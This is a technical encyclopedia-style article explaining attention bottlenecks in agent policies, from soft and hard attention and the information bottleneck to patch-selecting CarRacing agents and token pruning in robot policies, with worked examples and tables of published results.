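# Attention bottlenecks in agent policies: how restricting what an agent can see shapes what it learns

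## What an attention bottleneck is

An attention bottleneck is a component of an agent's neural network that passes only some of what the agent observes to the part of the network that chooses its actions. The agent may be a program playing a video game, a simulated car or a robot arm with a camera. Its raw input is usually large, since a single camera frame can hold tens of thousands of numbers, and most of that input has no bearing on the next action. Researchers build these components partly because they hope an agent that receives less input will learn better, and partly so that people can see what information the agent uses.

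### Policies and how they learn

A policy is the function, nearly always a neural network in this field, that turns what an agent observes into an action. The observation is everything the environment offers the agent at one step, before any restriction. It rarely captures the environment's full state. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) treats it as a partial and possibly noisy summary of that state, and many agents compensate by keeping a memory or receiving several recent frames at once.

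In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, the environment returns a numerical reward, and training adjusts the policy network to increase the expected sum of future rewards, with distant rewards usually counting for less. In imitation learning, a person or another program demonstrates the task, and training pushes the policy towards the demonstrated action for each observation. Neither method labels which part of the observation mattered. The network has to learn that from which actions succeed, but it may learn to rely on a spurious cue, a feature that goes with success in training but does not cause it.

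### Attention, with numbers

Attention is a calculation that mixes items according to how well each one matches a request, called the query. Every item, such as a word or a patch of an image, has a key, which is compared with the query, and a value, which holds the content the item can pass on. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, gave the version now in general use. The network multiplies the query with each key number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of how many numbers the key contains. A function called softmax then turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Learned matrices produce the queries, keys and values, so training can change what counts as a match.

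Suppose a driving agent has three items in view and its query is (1, 1, 1, 1).

| Item | Key | Query × key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | 10 |
| Road edge | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | 4 |
| Cloud | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 20 |

The output is 9.43, and most of it comes from the car. But the cloud still affects the output. If the cloud's value rises from 20 to 40, the output rises to 11.23, although nothing on the road has changed. This is soft attention, a weighted average in which weights can be small but never zero. Hard attention chooses some items and removes the rest. If it keeps only the car, the output is 10 whatever the cloud's value is.

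Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, built both soft and hard attention into an image-captioning system and pointed out that the same set of weights can be used for either. Under soft attention, the car's weight of 0.665 is its share of the blend, while under hard attention it is the probability that the network looks only at the car. Over many random draws, the hard version averages out to the same 9.43.

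Soft and hard attention are trained differently. Soft attention is smooth, so backpropagation, the standard method of tracing an error back to the weights that caused it, works as usual. Backpropagation can't trace errors through a hard choice, because a slightly higher score for one part of the image changes nothing until the choice flips. Xu and colleagues therefore trained the hard version with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning rule that samples choices and makes the ones with good results more likely. Its estimates of how to adjust the weights are noisy, so the team needed several extra techniques to reduce the noise, including replacing the sampled choice with the soft average for about half of the images.

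### When attention withholds something

Attention was introduced to machine translation to relieve a bottleneck. Translation networks of the time encoded each source sentence, whatever its length, as one vector of fixed size. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this vector limited the networks' performance, and used soft attention to give the part that produces the translation access to a separate vector for every source word. For networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 17.82 to 26.75.

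The layers of a transformer do not narrow it either. In self-attention every item has its own query, so three items go in and three come out. Vaswani and colleagues also add each step's input back to its output, which is called a residual connection. In the driving example, the car's position would take in very little from the cloud, but the cloud's own position would still carry the cloud's vector, and any later layer could read it. An attention map, a picture of the weight on each part of the input, might therefore show the cloud as almost dark even though the network had removed none of its information.

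Attention becomes a bottleneck when its output is smaller than its input and no other path bypasses it. *Perceiver* (2021), a general-purpose network, meets both conditions. For ImageNet photographs, all the queries come from a learned array of 512 vectors, and the image supplies only keys and values. The residual connection carries those vectors, not the image. The network attends to the image eight times, updating the same 512 vectors each time. *Tree Cross Attention* (2023) explains that in Perceiver IO, a successor, everything a prediction needs must therefore fit into a small, fixed number of vectors.

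The condition about other paths is easy to overlook. In the captioning system of Xu and colleagues, hard attention passes the vector of a single image location for each word. But the network also sets its starting memory from the average of all the location vectors, so it receives a blurred summary of the whole image before it chooses the first location. The chosen locations are therefore a slightly incomplete record of what the system used.

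### Measuring what passes

Counting vectors gives only a rough idea of how much information gets through, since a vector of a thousand numbers can carry a lot or almost none. The exact measure is mutual information, written I(X;Z), which is the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. It is zero when X and Z are unrelated, and one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

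Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, used this measure to define what a good summary is. They started from the observation that compression alone gives no guidance on what to keep. A transcript of a speech is far smaller than the recording and loses nothing about the words, but it is useless for identifying the speaker. Somebody has to name a target first. Given one, the best code is the one that makes this quantity as small as possible:

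L = I(Z;X) − β · I(Z;Y)

X is the input (for an agent, the observation), Z is the code that passes through the bottleneck, and Y is the target, such as the right action. β sets the weight of each bit of information Z carries about the target relative to each bit it keeps about the input.

In a simple game, the screen shows a ball on the left or the right against one of four background colours, with all eight combinations equally likely. The screen holds three bits of information, but the correct action depends only on the ball's position.

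| What the code keeps | I(Z;X) | I(Z;Y) | L at β = 0.5 | L at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The ball's side | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| The colour | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The whole screen | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |

The code that keeps the ball's side is best at β = 2, but at β = 0.5 information about the target has so little weight that the best code is empty. Some later work applies β to the compression term instead. For example, *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) maximises I(Z;Y) − β · I(Z;X), where a larger β means stronger compression. Values of β from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking which term β multiplies.

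The objective rewards any information that predicts the target, whether or not it is causal. If every training screen with the ball on the left happened to have a red or blue background, and every other screen a green or yellow one, then a single bit about the colour would score as well as one about the ball's side. A bottleneck also cannot add information about the target that the input lacked, as the review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) notes, so any benefit must come from what the rest of the network learns, or avoids learning, when it receives less. For inputs as large as images, the exact quantities are infeasible to compute, as Echchahed and Castro point out, so practical systems rely on a variational approximation, which adds noise to the code and penalizes the information in it.

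### Capacity, selection rule and place

A bottleneck has two separate properties, its capacity and its selection rule. Capacity is how much can pass at each step, measured in patches, tokens (the vectors that a transformer processes), numbers or bits. The selection rule determines which part of the observation passes. The designer can fix either one or let training set it, so "learned bottleneck" is unclear unless the reader knows which one is learned.

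*Perceiver* fixes its capacity at 512 vectors and learns its selection rule. *Mind the GAP* (2024), a visual reasoning model, uses a hand-written selection rule. It compares each spot in the image with its surroundings, goes to the spot that differs most, and passes on a small view of the region around it. A programmer who crops the score display out of every game frame imposes both the capacity and the selection rule. With the information bottleneck objective, training determines both, and the designer sets only how heavily to penalize the information let through.

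The two choices interact, since the imposed capacity can change the selection that training finds. *Dynamic Query Selection for Fast Visual Perceiver* (2022) reports attention maps for a Perceiver-style classifier of small images. With 64 queries, each query settled on a single patch, but with 16, each spread over a large region, though no one had specified this.

The effect of a bottleneck also depends on where it is placed. A bottleneck on the pixels removes visible pieces of the picture before the network processes it. Convolutional layers turn the picture into a feature map, a grid in which each cell summarises a neighbourhood of the picture. Echchahed and Castro distinguish attention that selects raw patches from attention that multiplies the cells of a feature map by weights. Multiplying leaves the grid the same size, so it restricts little unless a later step drops or merges cells.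 Even dropping a cell does not fully erase that part of the picture, because neighbouring cells contain some of the same information.

A bottleneck can also act on tokens. The robot policy in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* starts with 256 image tokens per camera view, and a module called a resampler reduces that number before the tokens reach the part that generates movements. The last place a bottleneck can act is on a final code, a single vector just before the action. By then the network has processed the whole observation and can select well what matters, but the numbers in the vector no longer correspond to any region a person could point to.

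### Why people build them

The most ambitious reason for using a bottleneck is to improve generalisation. If less information can pass, there are fewer accidental patterns to fit in training. *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025) proves a theorem about this for a question-answering system whose reasoning part receives the image only through a narrow interface. A smaller budget for the interface gives a smaller expected gap between performance in training and on new examples. The theorem concerns averages, and without extra assumptions it does not cover distribution shift, where new cases differ in kind from the training cases. Distribution shift is the harder and more interesting test for an agent. A small budget also doesn't protect against a spurious cue that fits in one bit, and Echchahed and Castro list poor generalisation to new settings among the weaknesses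 of attention-based agents.

The claim that a bottleneck reduces computation is easier to defend. The computation in self-attention grows with the square of the number of items, so each item the bottleneck removes reduces the work in every later layer. *General-purpose, long-context autoregressive modeling with Perceiver AR* (2022) calls a reduced number of vectors essential to controlling computation and memory. The attention step offsets some of the saving because it has its own parameters and usually has to read every item to score it.

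Interpretability, which Vaswani and colleagues mentioned as a "side benefit" of attention, is a main purpose for some designers of agents. Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, describe the policies of an agent that acts on a few image patches as "directly interpretable in pixel space". *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025) makes a similar claim for an agent that selects object-like segments of the image. If discarded patches have no other route to the part of the agent that chooses actions, hard attention guarantees that their content did not reach that part at that step. It does not reveal which of the selected patches drove the action, and the discarded patches may still have affected the outcome by competing for selection.

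### Human attention and the 2014 model

The idea comes from human perception. People can miss things in plain sight while they concentrate on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Tang and colleagues present it as a consequence of the selective attention that protects people from distraction. Six years earlier, *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih, Heess and colleagues, 2014) had started from eye movements. People look at one part of a scene after another and assemble the whole in memory, which saves effort and leaves out clutter compared with processing everything at once.

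Their model does the same in a loop. A sensor cuts several square patches around one point, each twice as wide as the one before, and shrinks them all to the same size, so the view is sharp in the centre and coarser further out. A recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step, combines this glimpse with information from earlier ones. One output then chooses an action and another chooses where to look next. The designers fixed the size and number of glimpses, while training determined their locations. In preliminary experiments the network also learned when to stop looking, so training determined the total amount it saw too. For image classification, the action output learned directly from the correct labels, much as in imitation learning. The location output always learned through REINFORCE, because nobody knows the best place to look in advance.

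The test images were handwritten digits placed somewhere on a larger canvas that also contained fragments of other digits. On canvases of 60 by 60 pixels, the model had an error rate of 5.23% with eight glimpses, against 7.83% for a convolutional network with roughly as many parameters. On canvases of 100 by 100 pixels, the error rates were 10.83% and 16.51%. The convolutional network was very small by later standards, so the margin is weak evidence about modern ones. The model also took in nearly as much input overall. On the smaller canvas, one glimpse comes to 432 numbers, 12% of the 3,600 pixels, but eight glimpses come to 3,456. The restriction applies at each step, and memory can undo much of it over several steps. The model probably benefited more from being able to look away from the clutter than from seeing little.

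Mnih and colleagues also trained an agent on a simple game, Catch, in which a paddle must meet a falling ball on a screen of 24 by 24 pixels. The only reward came at the end of each fall. After 20 million frames, the best agent caught the ball about 85% of the time. It had also learned to follow the ball with its gaze, although it was never directly rewarded for where it looked. The widest of its three patches was as wide as the screen, so the agent mostly lacked detail. Mnih and colleagues reported no agent with an unrestricted view of the same game, so it is unclear whether the restriction helped or hurt performance.

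## Choosing a few image patches and discarding the rest

In 2020, Tang and colleagues built an agent that uses a strict form of hard attention. At every step it picks ten small squares of the screen, a number fixed by the designers, and the part that chooses the action receives only the positions of those squares. The agent learned how to pick the squares during training. It played CarRacing, in which a car seen from above follows a winding track, and DoomTakeCover, in which the player dodges fireballs in a closed room.

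### One frame through the agent

The agent first resizes the frame to 96 by 96 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 27,648 numbers. A window of 7 by 7 pixels then slides across the image in steps of four pixels. It fits 23 times in each direction, so it cuts out 529 overlapping patches, and each patch holds 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 numbers. Stacked as rows, the patches form a matrix X with 529 rows and 147 columns. The attention matrix is

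A = softmax( (X·W_k)(X·W_q)ᵀ / √147 )

The learned matrices W_k and W_q reduce each patch to a four-number key and a four-number query. The softmax runs along each row, so the 529 weights in every row of A are positive and sum to one.

Tang and colleagues describe this matrix as a vote. Each patch has one vote, which it can split among all the patches, including itself. Row i shows how patch i splits its vote, and the sum of column j is the total that patch j receives. With three patches instead of 529, the result might look like this:

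| Votes cast by | For the corner marker | For the road edge | For the grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner marker | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Road edge | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Grass | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The agent then sorts the patches by their totals, keeps the top K, and drops the rest. An ordinary attention layer would instead use the weights to blend the patches' values, but this agent has no values. K is 10 in the main experiments. With K = 1 in the small example, the agent would keep only the corner marker.

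The agent then looks up the row and column of each chosen patch's centre and scales them to between 0 and 1. These 20 numbers go to the controller, an LSTM recurrent network with 16 units, which produces the action. The controller does not receive the colours inside the chosen patches.

Tang and colleagues were surprised that an agent could drive without knowing what is at the positions it receives. It can do so because the selection carries information about content. If the selector nearly always picks corner markers and road edges, then a position means that a corner marker or road edge is there. When the team sorted patches by their vote totals, the highest-ranked ones in CarRacing contained the red and white markers at the turns, and those in DoomTakeCover contained fire. Patches with totals near zero were mostly featureless.

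The agent also leaves out positional encoding, the usual way of telling an attention layer where each item is. A patch's total therefore depends on what the patches look like, not where they are, so two patches with identical pixels get the same total.

### How narrow the bottleneck is

The controller receives ten patch positions as twenty numbers, about 0.07% of the 27,648 colour values in the resized frame. The share of information is even smaller, because each position can take only 529 values. The positions arrive in order of rank, so there are 529 × 528 × … × 520 possible inputs, and the base-2 logarithm of that product is about 90. At most about 90 bits therefore pass per frame, compared with 221,184 bits in the resized frame at eight bits per colour value. The true flow is lower, since good choices tend to cluster around the same features and one frame resembles the next.

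This limit applies to what the controller receives, but the selector still reads all 529 patches. The limit also depends on what the lookup returns for each patch. Tang and colleagues note that it could instead return a colour histogram of the patch, or the output of convolutional layers centred on it. If those layers covered a large enough area, the controller would receive information about the whole image even though K was still 10.

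### Training without a gradient

As with any hard choice, backpropagation gives no useful signal for training the selector by gradient descent, which moves each parameter a little in the direction that helps. Suppose a small change to W_q raises the road edge's total in the example from 0.9 to 1.0. The corner marker still has the higher total, so the controller receives the same coordinates and the agent takes the same action. The gradient is therefore zero. It stays zero until the two totals cross, where the output jumps and the gradient is undefined. *VLA-ACL* (Du, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes the selection in a robot policy as "piecewise constant", with zero gradients almost everywhere.

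The controller's own parameters could still learn by gradient descent, since actions vary smoothly with them. The selector's could not. Tang and colleagues trained both parts together with CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, which needs only a score for each complete set of parameters. It works in a loop:

1. Draw 256 candidate sets of parameters from a bell-shaped distribution around a central set.
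2. Let each candidate play, and average its score over 16 episodes of CarRacing or 5 of DoomTakeCover.
3. Move the centre towards the candidates that scored best.
4. Change the width and the shape of the distribution, so that the next candidates vary more in directions that have paid off and less in others.

An abrupt change in which patches are selected does no harm here. If a candidate's W_q makes it select a corner marker instead of a patch of grass, the candidate scores higher and the centre moves towards it.

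One drawback of the method is that it tracks how every parameter varies with every other, in a table that grows with the square of the number of parameters. The agent has 3,667 parameters (592 each for keys and queries, and 2,483 for the controller and its output), so the table has about 13 million entries, which is manageable. For one of the baselines, which has 4.7 million parameters, the table would have about 22 trillion. The selector's small size is therefore a requirement of the training method as well as a selling point.

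The other drawback is the number of episodes that training requires. In CarRacing, each round of the loop tests 256 candidates for 16 episodes each, or 4,096 episodes. Rafael Pinto and Anderson Tavares re-ran the agent for *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects*. They report that the original training took 2,000 rounds, or about 8 million episodes. They could run only half as many rounds, with half as many candidates and half as many episodes per candidate, for an eighth of the total. With this shorter training, the patch-selecting agent averaged 889, below the 900 at which the game counts as solved.

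### Scores on the original games

In CarRacing, the agent loses 0.1 points at each step and gains 1,000/n points for each track tile it visits, where n is the total number of tiles on the track. In DoomTakeCover, it gains one point for every step it survives, up to 2,100, and the game counts as solved at 750. In both games, the threshold for solving applies to the average score over 100 consecutive episodes.

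The patch-selecting agent scored 914 ± 15 in CarRacing, where ± gives the standard deviation over episodes. Tang and colleagues compared it with three other agents. The world model, published two years earlier, scored 906 ± 21. It learns to compress frames into a code from which it can reconstruct them, and a small controller acts on that code. A genetic algorithm that evolved the world model's architecture end to end scored 903 ± 73. The best public implementation that Tang and colleagues could find of PPO, a standard gradient-based reinforcement learning method, scored 865 ± 159.

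In DoomTakeCover the new agent scored 1,125 ± 589 and the world model 1,092 ± 556. The 33-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 81 points, so 100 episodes are too few to tell which scores higher. These scores suggest that the agent matched the best earlier results but did not clearly beat them. Tang and colleagues attribute the wide spread in scores to fireballs that approach from outside the agent's view.

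It did so with far fewer parameters. The paper's claim of a thousandfold reduction is correct relative to the world model, which has 4,733,485 parameters, but PPO's network has 445,955, about 120 times as many as the new agent.

### Changing the scenery

Tang and colleagues also tested the agents, without further training, on versions of the games that looked different. In CarRacing, they randomly shifted the colours of the road and grass, covered both sides of the window with black bars, or placed a red blob ahead of the car and to its right. In DoomTakeCover, they raised the walls, changed the floor texture, or added a blue sign with text near the top of the screen. They reran the baselines for this comparison, so the baseline scores on the original games differ slightly from the published ones.

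| Environment | Patch-selecting agent | World model | Genetic algorithm | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing, original | 914 ± 15 | 901 ± 37 | 859 ± 79 | 865 ± 159 |
| Shifted colours | 866 ± 112 | 655 ± 353 | 442 ± 362 | 505 ± 464 |
| Black bars | 900 ± 35 | 166 ± 137 | 675 ± 254 | 615 ± 217 |
| Red blob | 898 ± 53 | 446 ± 299 | 833 ± 135 | 855 ± 172 |
| DoomTakeCover, original | 1,125 ± 589 | 959 ± 564 | not tested | not tested |
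| Higher walls | 934 ± 560 | 243 ± 104 | not tested | not tested |
| Different floor | 1,120 ± 613 | 218 ± 69 | not tested | not tested |
| Hanging text | 1,035 ± 627 | 240 ± 63 | not tested | not tested |

The patch-selecting agent's controller receives no colours, so a new floor texture or a darker road can harm its performance only by changing which patches get the most votes. A black bar is featureless, and featureless patches had received few votes in the original game. The world model, by contrast, had learned to encode whatever helped reconstruct the frame, including the walls and floor, so changing any of these gave its controller a misleading code. The shifted colours did affect the patch selector, which reads pixels, and the patch-selecting agent's spread rose from 15 to 112.

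Tang and colleagues write that the baselines fail these tests, but that is too strong for the red blob test, where PPO lost 10 points and the genetic algorithm 26, both well within their spreads. Besides lacking the bottleneck, the baselines differ from the agent in size, training method and what their controllers receive, so we cannot tell from the table how much of the agent's advantage comes from discarding patches.

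The team also acknowledges that its changes to the games "are catered to attention-based methods". All of them alter the scenery but not the road markings and fireballs that the agent relies on. The team expects that if those objects changed, the agent might do as badly as agents without such a bottleneck, or worse.

### Where the agent fails

The agent did badly in three other CarRacing tests. In the first, the team drew a second lane beside the real one. The selector picked patches on the false lane, and the car crossed over and drove there. Tang and colleagues say the agent's robustness comes from attending to the right thing, not from reasoning. The missing positional encoding probably contributes, since a road edge that looks right gets votes wherever it is, and the controller receives nothing that identifies which lane a position is in.

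The second test replaced the grass with online videos. The agent selected patches showing a cat with a white belly, or the fighters in an arcade game, and no longer followed the road.

The third replaced the grass with random noise. The agent trained on the ordinary game scored −58 ± 12, since all its selected patches landed on noise. The team then trained new agents from the start in the noisy version, but evolution still did not find a selector that picks out the road. The selected patches landed only on noise, leaving the road without any, yet the car got around the track, though not well. According to Tang and Ha (2020) in *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a blog post about the same agent, the controller appears to have estimated where the road was by comparing how many selected patches lay on the left and right of the screen.

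The team had wondered whether a smaller K would force the selector onto the road, so they varied it.

| K | Numbers passed per frame | Most bits per frame | Score in noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 45 | 452 ± 210 |
| 10 | 20 | 90 | 577 ± 243 |
| 20 | 40 | 180 | 660 ± 259 |

With K = 5 the selector still chose noise, and the agent drove worse. Performance kept improving as K rose to 20 or 30. This makes sense for an agent that infers the road from a gap, because more points around the gap show its outline better. The spreads are wide, so the exact slope means little, but if a tight limit pushed the agent towards relevant information, performance would be expected to fall as K rose.

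Limiting an agent to a few patches does not by itself make it choose them well. The reward has to drive that, through the training method, and here training settled on a poor arrangement that worked well enough to survive. Pinto and Tavares offer a possible explanation. In their experiments with a similar design, evolution tended to get stuck because the controller adapts to whatever the selector currently picks. A better selector then makes the agent worse at first, since the controller responds wrongly to the new choices. In the noise experiment, a candidate whose selector had found the road would have passed the road's position to a controller that steers away from selected patches.

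### Choosing better pieces

Pinto and Tavares kept the vote, the top-K choice and CMA-ES, but changed what the agent chooses between. Their agent reduces the frame to at most eight colours and treats each connected area of one colour as one proto-object. An average CarRacing frame contains about 13 proto-objects, compared with 529 patches. Eleven numbers describe each one, covering properties such as colour, area and centre position. In the main version K is 1, so the controller receives one pair of coordinates per frame, a tenth of what the earlier agent's controller received.

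With equal training budgets, this agent scored 910 in CarRacing and the patch-selecting agent scored 889, a difference far larger than chance would explain over 400 test runs. It has 1,406 parameters and trained in 36.5 hours on an ordinary processor, while the patch agent took 97 hours on a graphics card. One pair of coordinates was enough because the selector learned to choose the smaller area of grass, which is usually on the side the car must turn toward. With these two numbers from a good selector, the agent drove better than an agent given 40 numbers from a bad selector did in the noisy game, though the noisy game is harder.

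DoomTakeCover has more things to keep track of, and K = 1 did not improve the score there. The K = 1 agent scored 931 and the patch agent 959, a difference within the margin of error. The K = 1 agent ignored the fireballs, followed the rightmost monster and moved steadily from side to side, which works because the monsters aim at the player's current position. Pinto and Tavares suspect that the patch agent's controller may do something similar, although its selected patches fall on the fireballs. A version with K = 10 scored 1,193 and seemed to react to fireballs more, but it also had a larger attention module and larger image filters, so the gain can't be attributed to K alone.

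*Optimizing Sensory Neurons* (2025) adds an attention layer before the selection step. This layer turns four stacked greyscale frames into a map of 32 by 32 cells with 16 numbers each, and the 2020 agent then selects cells from the map. The system still relies on an evolution strategy, for the same reason as before. But a selected cell may not correspond to a spot on the screen, which weakens the original promise that people could see what the agent uses.

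### Getting a gradient through the choice

Evolution is impractical for the largest policies that discard part of their view, such as vision-language-action models. These robot policies take camera images and a written instruction, and they often have billions of parameters. Their designers drop image tokens mainly to save time, and they want to train the selector by gradient descent. A hard choice of which tokens to keep is not differentiable, so several methods replace it with something smoother during training.

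One way to train the selector is to sample its choices at random and reinforce those that turn out well, as the 2014 glimpse model did. This approach is still used for image recognition. In *LookThere! Sparse Vision by Reinforced Selection* (2026), the selector decides on large regions first, and dropping a region makes it more likely to drop the patches inside. For example, if the sky is irrelevant to recognizing a car, so are the birds in it. *LookWhere?* (2025) lists another method from image recognition, which makes a top-K choice differentiable during training by perturbing the scores. A single top-K choice can change abruptly when the scores change slightly, but the average over many random perturbations changes smoothly.

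A second workaround keeps the choice hard and takes the gradient from a soft copy. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Better You Learn, The Smarter You Prune*, use it in a robot policy called LightVLA. Each image token produces a query that depends on the instruction, and each query picks the one token with the highest score. During training the team adds random noise to the scores, which lets the policy try out different choices, and reduces the noise as training goes on. The selection then takes the form

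I = S_hard + S_soft − stopgrad(S_soft)

S_hard is one for the chosen token and zero for the others, and S_soft is the softmax over the same scores. The function stopgrad leaves a number unchanged but makes backpropagation treat it as a constant. The two soft terms cancel in value, so the policy receives exactly the chosen token. Only the middle term contributes to the gradient, so training updates the scores as if attention had been soft. The drawback is that the gradient is for a slightly different policy from the one that acts.

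LightVLA also has no fixed K. Several queries can pick the same token, which is then kept only once, so training affects how many tokens are kept as well as which ones. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the pruned policy needed 59% less computation than the original, and its success rate was 2.6% higher. Jiang and colleagues present this as evidence that discarding tokens can improve performance. But the pruned policy started from the original's trained parameters and was trained for 40,000 more steps, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

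Du and colleagues start with a soft choice and harden it gradually. A small network gives each token a score lᵢ, and the gate for that token is

sᵢ = F((lᵢ − θ)/α), with all the sᵢ adding up to K

F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and θ is a threshold that moves so that the gates always add up to K. A smaller α makes the choice sharper. For three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0 and K = 1, the gates are 0.645, 0.259 and 0.095 when α is 1. When α is 0.1, they are 0.997, 0.003 and 0.000, which is almost a hard choice. Training lowers α from 2 to 0.1 over 5,000 steps. A low gate moves a token towards the code that the same position would have in a black image, because the policy performs better with black patches than with zeros or noise. After training, the system switches to true top-K selection.

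The robot policy stays frozen. The scoring network learns to keep the robot's actions close to those the policy would choose with the full view and to those in human demonstrations. *APS-VLA* (2026) uses the same kind of gate, but its token scores must also help predict how the view will change. Its selector takes the instruction and the robot's joint positions as input along with the image.

*VLA-ACL* tests a common shortcut that skips the training and keeps the image tokens to which the instruction's words give the most attention. With 32 of 256 tokens kept per camera view, the shortcut succeeded in 44.8% of LIBERO tasks when the kept tokens were renumbered as if they were side by side, and in 89.5% when they retained their original positions in the image. The paper's trained selector reached 95.4%, compared with 96.8% for the policy with its full view. As with the 2020 agent, the tokens'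 positions are evidently a large part of what they contribute.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a planning agent whose attention is a compromise between soft and hard. The agent predicts the effects of an action only for a few selected objects. This "semi-hard" attention gives no weight to objects outside the top few, while those inside keep graded weights that a gradient can adjust. In the driving example, keeping the top two objects and rescaling their weights would give the car 0.731, the road edge 0.269 and the cloud exactly zero. The gradient can then shift weight between the car and the road edge, but it carries no direct signal about whether the cloud should have been selected.

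In the robot policies, the image encoder runs before the selector, so the selected tokens can contain information from the discarded ones, as in a feature map. Jiang and colleagues' LightVLA lets more of this information through because it always keeps one token that summarises the whole image. Every discarded patch can still influence the action through that token.

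## Summarising the view through the agent's own queries

Soft attention can also narrow an agent's view without discarding any part of it outright. It blends the whole frame into a few vectors, and backpropagation can train it without the workarounds that hard attention needs. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) built an Atari agent this way in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*. The agent's memory produces the queries, so what it has seen and done affects what it looks for in the next frame.

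### A forerunner with a single summary

Four years earlier, *Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network* (Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues, 2015) had let an agent's memory guide its attention. It started from DQN, an Atari agent that estimates the future reward of each action from the last four frames. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) had replaced one of DQN's layers with an LSTM, so that the agent could take in one frame at a time and remember earlier ones. Sorokin and colleagues put attention in front of that LSTM.

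The convolutional layers turn each frame into a grid of 7 by 7 cells with 256 numbers per cell. A small network scores every cell, using the cell's content and the LSTM's previous state, and softmax turns the scores into weights. The weighted sum of the 49 cells is a vector of 256 numbers, which is all the LSTM receives from the frame. A hard version samples one cell instead of summing them all and is trained with REINFORCE.

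| Game | DQN | Recurrent, no attention | Soft attention | Hard attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 241 | 72 | 11 | 20 |
| Seaquest | 1,284 | 1,421 | 7,263 | 3,005 |
| Space Invaders | 916 | 571 | 650 | 558 |
| Tutankham | 197 | 181 | 197 | 128 |
| Gopher | 1,976 | 3,512 | 5,356 | 2,510 |

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that must surface regularly for oxygen. The soft agent learned to do this, but the hard one never did. Sorokin and colleagues attributed the hard agent's failure to REINFORCE converging on a mediocre solution. In Breakout, where a paddle must meet a moving ball, both attention agents did very badly. Training the LSTM on sequences of ten steps instead of four improved their scores, but not to DQN's level.

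### From one frame to four answers

The 2019 agent receives a colour frame of 210 by 160 pixels. Convolutional layers reduce it to a grid of 27 by 20 cells, and a convolutional LSTM, a recurrent layer that keeps a memory for each cell, adds information from earlier frames. Mott and colleagues call these layers the vision core:

O(t), s_vis(t) = vis( X(t), s_vis(t−1) )

X is the frame, s_vis is the vision core's memory, and O is the grid, with 128 numbers per cell. Eight of these numbers are the cell's key, and the other 120 are its value.

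The agent then attaches the same 64 numbers to both the key and the value of a cell. These numbers, the spatial basis, label the cell's position and never change. Each is the product of one wave running down the grid and one running across it, for example

S(i,j) = cos(πui/27) · cos(πvj/20)

for the cell in row i and column j, where u and v set how fast the waves vary. With u = v = 1, the number is 1 in the top left corner, close to −1 in the top right, and close to 1 again in the bottom right. One wave pattern cannot tell opposite corners apart, but 64 different ones give every cell its own label.

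A second LSTM chooses the actions. A small network reads this LSTM's state from the previous step and produces four queries of 72 numbers each:

q¹, q², q³, q⁴ = Q( s(t−1) )

For each query, the agent computes a score for every cell and applies softmax across the whole grid:

A(i,j) = exp( Σ_l q_l · K_l(i,j) ) / Σ_i′,j′ exp( Σ_l q_l · K_l(i′,j′) )

K is the key with its position label, and the weights A(i,j) of the 540 cells add up to one. The answer to the query is the weighted sum of the values V, again with their labels:

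a_c = Σ_i,j A(i,j) · V_c(i,j)

The agent computes this sum separately for each of the 184 numbers in a value, so one answer has 184 numbers and no longer has rows or columns. The four answers then go to the second LSTM, via a small network that the equation leaves out:

o(t), s(t) = LSTM( a¹, …, a⁴, q¹, …, q⁴, s(t−1) )

The output o(t) yields the action and an estimate of future reward, called the value estimate. The LSTM also receives the queries, the previous action and the previous reward.

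The grid of values, with position labels, holds 540 × 184 = 99,360 numbers, and the four answers hold 736, a reduction by a factor of 135. The current frame can affect the action only through these answers, so they form a full bottleneck, though a much wider one than in the 2020 patch-selecting agent, whose controller received 20 numbers. Training determines how the agent selects information within the capacity set by the designers.

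The agent produces its queries before it processes the frame they apply to, so it can't change them in response to something that has just appeared. But the keys come from the current frame, so a query for enemies will still find a new enemy.

### Why the sum favours sharp attention

Suppose the ball in Breakout is in column 4, the paddle is in column 16, and the position label is the column number. If a query gives each a weight of 0.5, the answer is column 10, where there is nothing. A ball in column 8 and a paddle in column 12 would give the same answer. With a weight of 0.98 on the ball, the answer is 4.24, which is close enough to aim for. An agent that blends the two positions misses the ball and loses reward, so training pushes the weights towards one object or the other.

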